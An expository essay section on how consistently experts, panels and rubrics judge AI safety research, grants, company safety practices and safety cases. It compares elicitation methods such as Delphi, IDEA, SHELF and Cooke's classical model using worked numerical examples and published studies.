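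### Twelve reviewers and one institute

Open Philanthropy, which funded the study with the two camps, ran an unusually thorough review of alignment research in 2016 while considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI worked on mathematical theories of how an ideal AI system would reason. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed recent MIRI papers. The advisers included Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy, one staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to discuss it.

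They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what an intelligent graduate student could do in one to three years without a supervisor, and that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might support. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered.

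The individual reviews varied more. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of a paper on software that can prove things about its own proofs. The outside academic was impressed, estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and supported follow-up work. One internal adviser rated the paper's promise for AI safety as "Fairly typical" and the other as "Less promising than usual".

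Most of that gap comes from Open Philanthropy asking the academic and the advisers different questions. It asked the academic about novelty, technical quality and what the results add to theories of good reasoning, and it asked the advisers how promising the paper was for making AI safe. Both advisers thought the paper made progress on its problem, but both doubted that the problem would arise in real AI systems. Their ratings were only one step apart, and their reasons were even closer.

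These papers were not easy to judge, even though people could check their mathematics. An academic who reviewed another MIRI paper thought its theorems seemed correct but saw little use for them in modelling real decisions. A second academic wrote that the paper's significance was largely subjective. The internal adviser was pessimistic about the paper's value for safety, but thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the result.

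MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without longer conversations than they had time for. If that was right, an unfavourable review is only weak evidence against real progress. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if the progress was real and 90% of the time if it wasn't. An unimpressed reviewer should then lower a funder's probability of real progress only from 50% to 47%. But researchers whose work was worthless could make the same prediction. MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviewers may have reacted as they did because it explained its work poorly, and that the importance of the work might be hard to see from the papers alone.

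In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's director, Soares (2016), traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs that the papers didn't address. MIRI thought it harder to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and easier to influence which kind of AI arrives first. Soares also agreed that two of the papers were not very compelling on their own. He said they mattered because each solved half of a problem and the obvious ways of combining the halves failed, which led MIRI to a more general result called logical induction. Reviewers who read one paper at a time could easily miss this.

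A year later, Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. Its advisers on balance remained sceptical, but it reasoned that there was now a stronger case that the research had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable. A funder looking for such long shots may sensibly give one enthusiastic review more weight than it would get in an average. But if each qualified reviewer has a 10% chance of loving a worthless proposal, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will love it.

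### Putting numbers on research and grants

In the earlier of two small experiments, Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, asked six researchers for numerical comparisons of the value of 15 works (Sempere 2022, *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*). The works ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers ranked them in similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. One thought the most valuable work was worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable, while another put the ratio at about 4 trillion.

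The researchers also contradicted themselves. One participant's step-by-step comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when comparing the two directly, the same person said it was 33 times as valuable. Each researcher spent only an hour or two on the task, and some were unsure what "value" meant, so more time and clearer instructions would probably have helped.

In the second experiment, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to value nine AI safety grants four years after Open Philanthropy made them. Five of them used two methods, comparing pairs of grants and comparing each grant with a reference, and gave ranges that they were supposed to be 90% sure contained the answer.

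In 19 of 45 cases (42%), the same person's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap, so at least one had to be wrong. If both methods had produced ranges that were right 90% of the time, this could have happened in at most about 20% of cases. The ranges were too narrow, although a few participants gave 80% ranges, which explains a little of the excess. A funder who asked each expert only once, with one method, would not have seen this inconsistency.

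About a month later the group discussed the grants for an hour, and afterwards their ranges mostly overlapped. This is only weak evidence of agreement, because a range can be wide enough to overlap with almost anything. One person's range for a grant to study the global politics of AI ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere treats the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, mentions social pressure as another possible cause, and suggests having a separate group repeat the exercise. The participants had also read a briefing by Sempere that included some opinions about the grants, which may have anchored them.

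Sempere came to prefer estimates that spell out how a grant would reduce risk, because other people can check the steps. One example in the post assumes a 12% chance of AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that someone builds it in Britain if so, a 90% chance that DeepMind is the builder, and a research centre that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the first three probabilities by the 5-point improvement gives a risk reduction of 0.16 percentage points, but the post gives 0.081 because it also multiplies by the initial 50%. A reader can find and correct this error, but has no way to check a bare statement that one grant accounts for 71% of the total value. The 5-point improvement is still a guess, and Sempere thought it could easily be ten times too high.

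### Company grades and staff surveys

Some reviews cover everything a company does about safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of independent reviewers graded nine AI companies. The highest grade was a C+, and three companies failed. The top three scores were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

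These rankings should come with a measure of how much the reviewers disagreed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ by 0.27 points. If the difference between each reviewer's scores for the two companies had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average difference across a panel of eight would have a standard error of 0.28, so a second panel could quite easily reverse their order. A second panel would be much less likely to eliminate the gap between a C+ and an F.

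Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The companies may have changed their practices, or the reviewers may have had different evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that the panel for the previous edition used public material and survey answers from only five of the eight companies. A company that publishes little may get a low grade because its safety work is poor or because outsiders can't see that work.

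The grades also depend on reviewers' values. For example, the Future of Life Institute says reviewers criticised Anthropic for its military work. Two reviewers who agree on how likely a company is to cause a catastrophe could still grade it differently because they disagree about defence contracts.

AI companies have also begun to survey their own staff for risk assessments. Bowkis and colleagues cite a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. This difference in agreement may partly reflect the question format, since a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close each person was to saying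 yes.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. If 17% of the company's researchers would have said yes, everyone in a random sample of 16 would still say no about 5% of the time. Colleagues who use the same model and talk to each other every day don't form independent judgments, and their employer has an interest in the answer. But they know the model far better than outsiders, so a company could reasonably keep the survey and also ask the same questions of an outside panel with similar access.

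### Do safety engineers find the same hazards?

Safety engineers have assessed accidents that have not happened yet for decades, and they have sometimes tested whether two teams reach the same result. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method, a team maps a process, lists the ways each step could go wrong, and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect.

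In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009), two hospital teams in the same British organisation separately analysed the use of two antibiotics. The teams described the process in similar ways, but only 17% of the failures they identified were common to both, and their scores also differed. The study compared only one pair of teams, but giving antibiotics is a familiar procedure with a long record of errors. Two panels listing the ways an alignment method could fail would have much less experience to draw on.

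The overlap between two panels' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose each panel finds 40 hazards, and 10 are on both lists. The second panel found a quarter of the first panel's hazards. If the panels work independently and all hazards are equally easy to find, it probably found about a quarter of all hazards, so there are about 160 in total. Together the panels found 70, so about 90 remain undiscovered. If both panels tend to overlook the same obscure hazards, the true number is higher. Reviewers of a safety case could estimate missed flaws the same way, provided they list the flaws they find before talking to each other.

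Nuclear engineers have a related problem when they estimate the probability that an operator makes a particular mistake. In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra gave 15 teams the same nuclear plant tasks to analyse. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, even between teams using the same method. A later American study compared analysts' predictions with how real crews performed in a simulator. Teams using the same method again differed widely, partly because they had understood the scenario differently before calculating anything.

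Human error is easier to study than AI catastrophe, because some error rates are known. In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan tested 30 British assessors on 30 tasks with known error rates, and 72% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. That can be accurate enough to separate a common mistake from a very rare one, but it would rarely be enough to tell whether a safeguard halves a risk.

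Safety cases for AI usually end in an unqualified claim, such as that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how to assign a level of confidence to such a claim. They used an engineering method called Assurance 2.0 to assess an argument that a model isn't capable enough to give much help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to justify a number for overall confidence, but trying to produce one exposed weaknesses in the argument.

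Alignment proposals and safety cases are hard to judge partly because reviewers must again work out how their doubts combine. Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be about 60% sure that all ten hold (0.95¹⁰). The reviewer should be 95% sure if the claims are either all true or all false because they share one underlying doubt, and 50% sure if no two claims could be false together. A shared doubt makes the conclusion more reliable here than independent doubts would, but it made the conclusion much less reliable in the example of the ten papers. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the conclusion requires every claim or each claim supports it separately.

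Barrett and colleagues also propose ranking possible objections to a safety case, so that developers investigate the most important first, and explaining the remaining doubts to the executives who decide on release. To make the confidence figures for individual claims easier to reproduce, they suggest using several instances of a language model as a Delphi panel. Anyone could rerun the panel to check whether it gives the same answer. But instances of one model are likely to share blind spots, so agreement between two runs would be much weaker evidence than agreement between two groups of people.

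## Do structured group methods make judgments repeatable?

Structured elicitation replaces an ordinary committee meeting with a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert judgments. People who recommend it may be claiming that it brings panel members' judgments closer together, that a second panel would give the same answer, or that the answer is more accurate. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, in the staged grant reviews described earlier, ordinary discussion raised agreement within panels but not between them.

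### One question, four procedures

Suppose a government is considering a law requiring outside auditors to test every large AI model before release. It wants to know how much the law would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years. Three experts, A, B and C, privately estimate reductions of 1, 4 and 10 percentage points.

In the **Delphi** method, a coordinator collects the three figures and the reasons for them, removes the names, and sends everyone a summary. C might learn that somebody expects companies to choose lenient auditors. The experts then answer again, and the coordinator repeats the process for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. If the last answers are 2, 4 and 7, the coordinator reports the median, 4. The experts need not meet, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in person, but it is harder to ask C what they meant by "audit".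 The MIT study of AI risks used three Delphi rounds.

**IDEA** stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert studies the material alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. The group then sees everyone's anonymous figures and reasons, and discusses them with a facilitator. Expert A may have assumed that auditors would see only published documents, while expert C assumed they would have full access to the model. After the discussion, each expert privately estimates again, and a formula combines the results. This is often a simple average, so second estimates of 2, 4 and 6 would give a group answer of 4. The facilitator doesn't ask for consensus. Scores stay anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure, according to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol.

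**SHELF.** In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the group has to agree on a whole probability distribution. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. The experts practise on a toy problem and declare their interests and their evidence. Each then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles, and the facilitator fits a curve to each set and shows the group all the curves. After discussion, the experts settle on the curve that a rational impartial observer would draw after hearing everything they said. C can therefore accept a curve centred on 4 points without giving up a personal estimate of 10. Finally, the facilitator states what the agreed curve implies, such as a one in four chance that the law achieves less than 2 points, and the group adjusts the curve if that looks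 wrong.

Roger Cooke, a Dutch-based risk analyst, developed the **classical model**, which weights experts' answers by their results on test questions. The experts answer these alongside the question about audits, and the organiser already knows the test answers or soon will. For each quantity, the experts give three values: a low one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that they think it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

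### How test questions become weights

Cooke's score has two parts, calibration and informativeness, which Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain in detail. An expert's three values divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, these intervals should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call those shares $p_k$, and call the shares they actually catch on $M$ test questions $s_k$. The mismatch is

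$$2M \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. It is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 for a very poor one.

Informativeness rewards experts for committing themselves. If $r_k$ is the share of the whole plausible range that each interval takes up, the score for one question is

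$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}.$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14. Each expert's overall score is the average over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness, but is zero if calibration is below a cut-off, here 0.05. The next table shows this calculation for the three invented experts after ten test questions.

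| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0 |

C gave very narrow ranges, and the true value fell outside them six times in ten. Even without the cut-off, C's weight would have been about 0.4%. B's calibration score is half of A's, but B is twice as informative, so the two get almost equal weight.

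Suppose the experts put the chance that audits lower the risk by more than 5 points at 10%, 40% and 90%. A plain average gives 47%, while Cooke's weights give 0.51 × 10% + 0.49 × 40%, or about 25%. The government gets a much less hopeful answer because Cooke's method gives C's 90% no weight, based on C's answers to ten questions about something else.

The difference between A and B could easily mean nothing. Hanea and Nane construct two experts with exactly these counts, whose answers are identical except that the lower-scoring expert got four of the middle values exactly right. The method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower half of the range, so those four correct answers moved the expert's counts away from the expected pattern and lowered the score. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences when both scores are well above 0.05, but the weights depend on such differences.

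### Narrower answers may be conformity

A panel's answers can easily converge, and its average appear more precise, without the experts learning anything. Suppose five experts see the group's average and each moves halfway towards it. The spread of their answers halves, but the average stays the same. If the standard deviation was originally 4 points, the average had a standard error of 4/√5, or 1.8 points. Calculating the standard error from the revised answers gives 0.9, although a second panel's average would differ from the first's by just as much as before.

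Telling learning from conformity requires questions with known answers. The repliCATS project (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science) has used IDEA on many such questions. Its participants estimate the probability that a published claim in the social and behavioural sciences will replicate, meaning that a new study would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. A US defence research agency funded the project as part of a programme to build automated tools for the same task. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months, and that workshop assessments took under half an hour each on average.

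*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports a validation study in which 25 people, mostly young psychologists, judged 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. After discussion, 254 of the 625 estimates moved closer to the truth, 121 moved further away and 250 did not change. Of the 25 participants, 20 became more accurate overall. Conformity alone could explain some of this improvement, because a group's average is usually more accurate than a typical member's guess. But the written comments also describe participants learning from the discussion. One had missed a crucial point about a study's design and lowered an estimate from 70% to 50% when others explained it.

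A later repliCATS study, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024), found much less benefit. It compared 98 experienced participants, mostly graduate students and researchers, with 88 beginners, nearly all undergraduates. The experienced participants were no more accurate after discussion than before. The beginners changed their estimates more, and their estimates were on the correct side of 50% somewhat more often. People who know little about a task have more to learn from each other, and they may also be more willing to go along with the group.

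In the comparison by Williams, Wilson and Wilson, the curves that SHELF groups agreed on also tended to be narrower than the mathematical combinations of the members' separate curves. The researchers say this could reflect either a real gain in knowledge or overconfidence.

### Would a second panel agree?

Few studies give the same question to separate panels that follow the same procedure. One exception is the repliCATS validation study, in which five groups of five people all judged the same 25 claims. A participant's group had almost no effect on their accuracy. So, at least in these five groups, the procedure's accuracy didn't depend on a lucky mix of people or an especially good facilitator.

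Equally accurate groups can still disagree about individual claims, though. Two groups that each classify 21 of 25 claims correctly could disagree about as many as eight, if each group's four mistakes are on different claims from the other's. For a funder who cares about one proposal, agreement on individual claims matters more than similar totals.

Marcoci and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the pooled estimates of beginners and those of experienced participants across 100 claims about the pandemic. The scores of the two committees in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment were about as close (0.55), even though the committees followed a much less strict procedure. Two experienced panels would probably agree better than an experienced panel and a panel of undergraduate beginners, so 0.48 may underestimate agreement in the usual case.

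A separate team ran a prediction market on the same 100 claims. The market's final prices had a correlation of 0.68 with the experienced participants' estimates and only 0.35 with the beginners'. The market and the experienced panels may have agreed partly because the market's opening prices came from the p-values in the original papers, which experienced readers also look at.

Cooke's method is particularly weak on repeatability because its answer can depend on one or two people. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. In 12 of them, the most commonly used version of the weights produced a group answer with the same scores as the best expert's own. The calibration scores of the best and worst experts in a panel typically differed by a factor of 890,000. Leaving out a single test question can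 also change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. A second panel would have a different best expert, and a second set of test questions might pick a different best expert from the same panel. The method can still be accurate, and its supporters have mostly tested it for accuracy, but good results on those tests are little evidence that two panels would give the same answer.

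For questions about AI, the choice of panel members may matter more than the procedure. Suppose an organiser randomly recruits panels of ten from a pool split equally between the two camps of the adversarial collaboration, whose initial median estimates were about 0.1% and 25%. The mean estimates of two panels would typically differ by about 4 percentage points. The medians would be much less stable, because a panel that happened to have six sceptics would give 0.1%, while one with six concerned members would give 25%. The organiser can prevent this variation by fixing the mix in advance, but that choice then largely determines the result.

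SHELF would face the same division. Its facilitator can ask what an impartial observer would believe, but the two camps may disagree about that as well. Williams, Wilson and Wilson mention that a group with two rival hypotheses may have to produce two distributions. These would represent such a panel's views more honestly than a single curve centred on 12%, a figure that nobody on the panel believes.

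### Are the answers more accurate?

In the repliCATS validation study, the participants' average estimate of the chance that a claim would replicate was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the 25 claims. Earlier surveys and prediction markets on replication were right for between 61% and 86% of claims. With so few claims, the method's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. Fraser and colleagues also urge caution because most of the claims came from psychology, the participants' own field, and some participants may have known the results. Facilitators asked people who were sure of an outcome to stay out of the discussion, but those people still gave estimates.

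The COVID-19 study avoided that problem, because nobody knew the outcomes yet. It also used preprints, which no journal had reviewed, about a subject that hardly existed a year earlier. Researchers then ran 29 replications with enough data to be informative, and 19 succeeded.

| Way of predicting the 29 replications | Correct | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced participants, after discussion | 61% | 0.25 |
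| Beginners, after discussion | 69% | 0.18 |
| Prediction market, final price | 69% | 0.41 |
| Formula using the original p-values | 76% | 0.47 |

(The participants' percentages are for individuals, and their correlations are for pooled estimates.) Marcoci and colleagues conclude that both kinds of participants did better than chance, meaning better than 50%. But someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time, more often than the experienced participants were. With only 29 claims, the participants' correlations with the outcome are too small to distinguish from zero. A formula that used only a paper's p-value did best.

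Experience made no clear difference to accuracy. The experienced participants scored almost twice as high as the others on a quiz about statistics and research practices, but their average error was practically the same. They did agree more closely with the market. An organiser who judged the two kinds of panel by how well they matched another source would therefore have preferred the experienced one, with little or no gain in accuracy.

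IDEA did better in another study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), which randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. When checked against the outcomes, the groups' pooled answers were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion had improved both. Much of that gain comes from averaging, which is also possible with a plain survey. A 2020 follow-up by Hemming and others added Cooke's weights to IDEA and found that they could improve the pooled answers but were not guaranteed to.

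The main argument for testing experts is that many do badly. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke's weights gave a better combined score than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but that comparison uses the same test questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours Cooke's weights.

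Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, therefore proposed a stricter check that leaves out one test question, recalculates the weights from the rest, and measures how well the panel predicts the missing answer. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended the check to 40 studies and found no significant advantage.

Colson and Cooke reply that this check is unfair, and their example is convincing. One expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. Ten tosses give five heads and five tails, so the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined probability of tails is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the expert who expects heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the panel's probability for the missing tail drops to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%. If a head is left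 out instead, the panel's probability for that head also drops to 32%. Whichever toss is left out, the weights shift towards the expert who is worse at predicting it.

In their own check, they set the weights using 80% of the test questions and predicted the other 20%, for every possible split. Cooke's weights performed better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

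This is good evidence that Cooke's weights add something, though it may not be what a government wants. Each method's score is its calibration multiplied by its informativeness. On the questions held back, Cooke's weights had only about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights, but they won because their distributions were about twice as informative. For a decision about catastrophic risk, where overconfidence may be the more dangerous mistake, some people would prefer the wider and better calibrated answer from equal weights. Cooke also devised the scoring rule, which might favor his weights. But the advantage isn't only a product of that rule, because in an earlier analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, the median from Cooke's weights was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of predictions.

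Other critics doubt that a short test can identify good experts. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments, while most of these studies had about ten test questions.

SHELF and the classical model are rarely compared directly. Williams, Wilson and Wilson knew of no earlier comparison when they ran theirs, with three specialists who were helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The specialists answered ten test questions separately and then again as a SHELF group. The logarithmic and quadratic scores in the table both reward distributions that put a lot of probability close to the true answer.

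| Method | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on two of the three measures and the classical model did best on the other. The study used only one panel and ten questions, so the ranking could easily change if it were repeated. The comparison also gave SHELF an advantage, because its group answered after a discussion, while the classical model combined answers given before the discussion. Some of SHELF's lead may come from the discussion rather than from having to agree on one curve. An IDEA panel, whose members discuss the questions but don't have to agree, would help separate these two effects, but the study didn't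 include one.

### Test questions for an event without precedent

Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real question. Hanea and Nane therefore recommend test questions from the same field and in the same format as the real one, preferably about results that will come out shortly after the experts answer. They would use past facts from a neighbouring field only as a last resort. For an elicitation lasting a day or more, they recommend at least 15 test questions.

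One example from a neighbouring field concerns a parasite that had begun to infect a new species of oyster. Nobody had data on that combination, so the test questions covered the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the newly infected species. A biologist who understands those cases will plausibly understand the new one too.

For an AI catastrophe, it is much harder to find a closely related question that can be checked soon. An organiser who wants to know what compulsory audits would achieve could ask experts how many dangerous flaws an audit team will find next month, or how far a new safeguard will cut the success rate of attacks in an ongoing experiment. These questions have the right format, because they concern the effect of a measure, and their answers arrive quickly. But they test whether experts can predict measured behaviour. The disagreement about audits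 is largely over whether such measurements are evidence about a disaster that has never happened, and an expert who predicts experiments very well can still be wrong about that.

Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill transfers from one type of task to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the relationships between quantities. The 2022 tournament suggests a similar problem for forecasts about AI. Weighting forecasters by their performance on its short-run questions would have favoured some over others, but would not have favoured either side of the dispute about existential risk.

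The classical model is also technically hard to apply to catastrophes. Analysts have developed and tested it for quantities such as a number of infections, where the true value can eventually be checked against an expert's range, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Cooke proposed a version for the probabilities of events, but it needs many more test questions, and analysts have seldom used it. An expert could instead give a range for how many percentage points audits take off the risk, but no later observation will show whether the range contained the true value.

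Delphi, IDEA and SHELF avoid these problems only because they don't require test questions. Their results can't be checked against an AI catastrophe either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It points out that there are few data on harm AI has caused, which makes it hard to validate such estimates even for a danger that already exists.

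## Do rubrics and smaller questions produce more agreement?

Delphi, IDEA and SHELF change how a group arrives at an answer, but the question may still be very large. An organiser can also replace it with several smaller ones. A rubric lists criteria and describes what each score means. A risk model splits a disaster into steps, and experts estimate each one. Both make it easier to see where experts disagree, but the evidence that they increase agreement is mixed.

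### Written rules for judging medical trials

Medical researchers use a detailed rubric called RoB 2 to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. According to *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2*, the rubric covers five areas, including missing data and how researchers measured the outcome. Raters answer set questions in each area, and an algorithm turns their answers into a verdict of low risk of bias, some concerns or high risk of bias. The rubric's designers wanted it to be more reliable than the version it replaced.

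The rubric alone didn't produce much agreement. *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020) found low reliability among four raters. *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022) then tested whether written instructions would help. Four raters applied RoB 2 to 16 trials of cannabis-based treatments for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, their kappa for the overall verdict was −0.15, slightly worse than chance. They then wrote a guide to answering RoB 2's questions for this disease and treatment. Practising and writing the guide took about 40 hours. Afterwards, kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the other 11, and the average time per trial fell from nearly three hours to 41 minutes.

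If the first five trials were the practice trials, as seems likely from the numbers, the fairest comparison is between −0.15 and 0.11, because the 0.42 comes from different trials, which may have been easier to judge. The raters had also written the guide themselves, so the study doesn't show how well it would work for a panel that had only read it.

A small experiment, *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, used raters who hadn't written the rules. It randomly assigned four beginners to minimal or intensive training in the older version of the rubric, and they rated 56 trials of physical therapy for knee pain. The intensively trained pair agreed with each other almost perfectly, with kappas from 0.93 to 1 across items, compared with 0 to 0.38 for the other pair. But the trained pair's agreement with experienced raters was lower, from 0.41 to 0.90. Intensive training seems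 to have made the two beginners rate almost identically without making them match the experts as closely. With only two people in each group, though, the trained pair may have been more alike to begin with.

### Scoring each criterion before reaching a verdict

Employers have a similar problem with job interviews, where an early impression can affect how the interviewer interprets everything afterwards. In 1956 Daniel Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli army, replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) reports that the average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than an intuitive verdict after an ordinary interview. An intuitive verdict given after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with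 the average worked best.

Dozens of later studies have also found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions. That is evidence of validity, but it comes from hiring, where employers can later see how well the recruits did.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned the idea into a procedure for business decisions, the mediating assessments protocol. A funder could use it to judge the dilemma training that Anthropic tried on Claude. Before looking at the evidence, the funder would choose a few criteria, such as whether the training changes measured behaviour, whether the change carries over to unfamiliar situations, and whether developers lose a warning sign. A different person would score each criterion, using only the evidence relevant to it and without seeing the other scores. If possible, they would rank the proposal as a percentile among others they know. The panel would then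 review the scores one at a time, starting with any criterion that could rule the proposal out, and nobody would give an overall opinion until the panel had seen every score.

The protocol would make it hard to overlook the audit results just because the honeypot scores were impressive. Two panels using it might still reach different decisions, because it deliberately has no fixed weights. One panel could care most about the improved behaviour and another about the lost warning sign. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony prefer to leave room for informed intuition, and think executives would reject a formula anyway. Their main example is a venture capital firm whose members said the protocol saved time and improved several investments, but measuring its effects on the firm's results will take years.

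### Agreeing on facts and agreeing on standards

Rubrics can produce high agreement when the answer is written down somewhere. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, had two trained coders score 11 AI benchmarks on eight properties, such as whether a benchmark measures how a model handles unclear requests. The coders scored each property 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (explicitly measured), and had to support every score above 0 with a quotation and page number from the benchmark's paper. They gave the same score in 92% of the 88 cases, with a kappa of 0.85.

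Agreement was weakest on unclear requests (kappa 0.58), because the coders found it hard to tell benchmarks that measure the ability to handle such requests from those that only touch on it. The researchers settled doubtful cases by counting only explicit measurement. This rule makes the coding easier to repeat, but it is partly a convention, and another team could reasonably have chosen a looser one.

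Experts find it much harder to agree on whether something is good enough. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated the responses on eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions. The ICC for a single rater was still only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about responses to messages involving hallucinations or suicide, and least about those involving attention deficit disorder.

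The lowest ICC was for how clearly a response set out the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 96% of those that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a response could score high only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

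Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such differences. That seems too strong for this scale. If the rubric had specified whether a reminder was necessary, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on which responses contained one. But somebody would have had to choose that standard first, and their agreement wouldn't show that reminders keep patients safer. A rubric for safety cases could likewise define "adequate testing" as testing by an outside auditor. Reviewers would then agree on which companies had done it but might still disagree about whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

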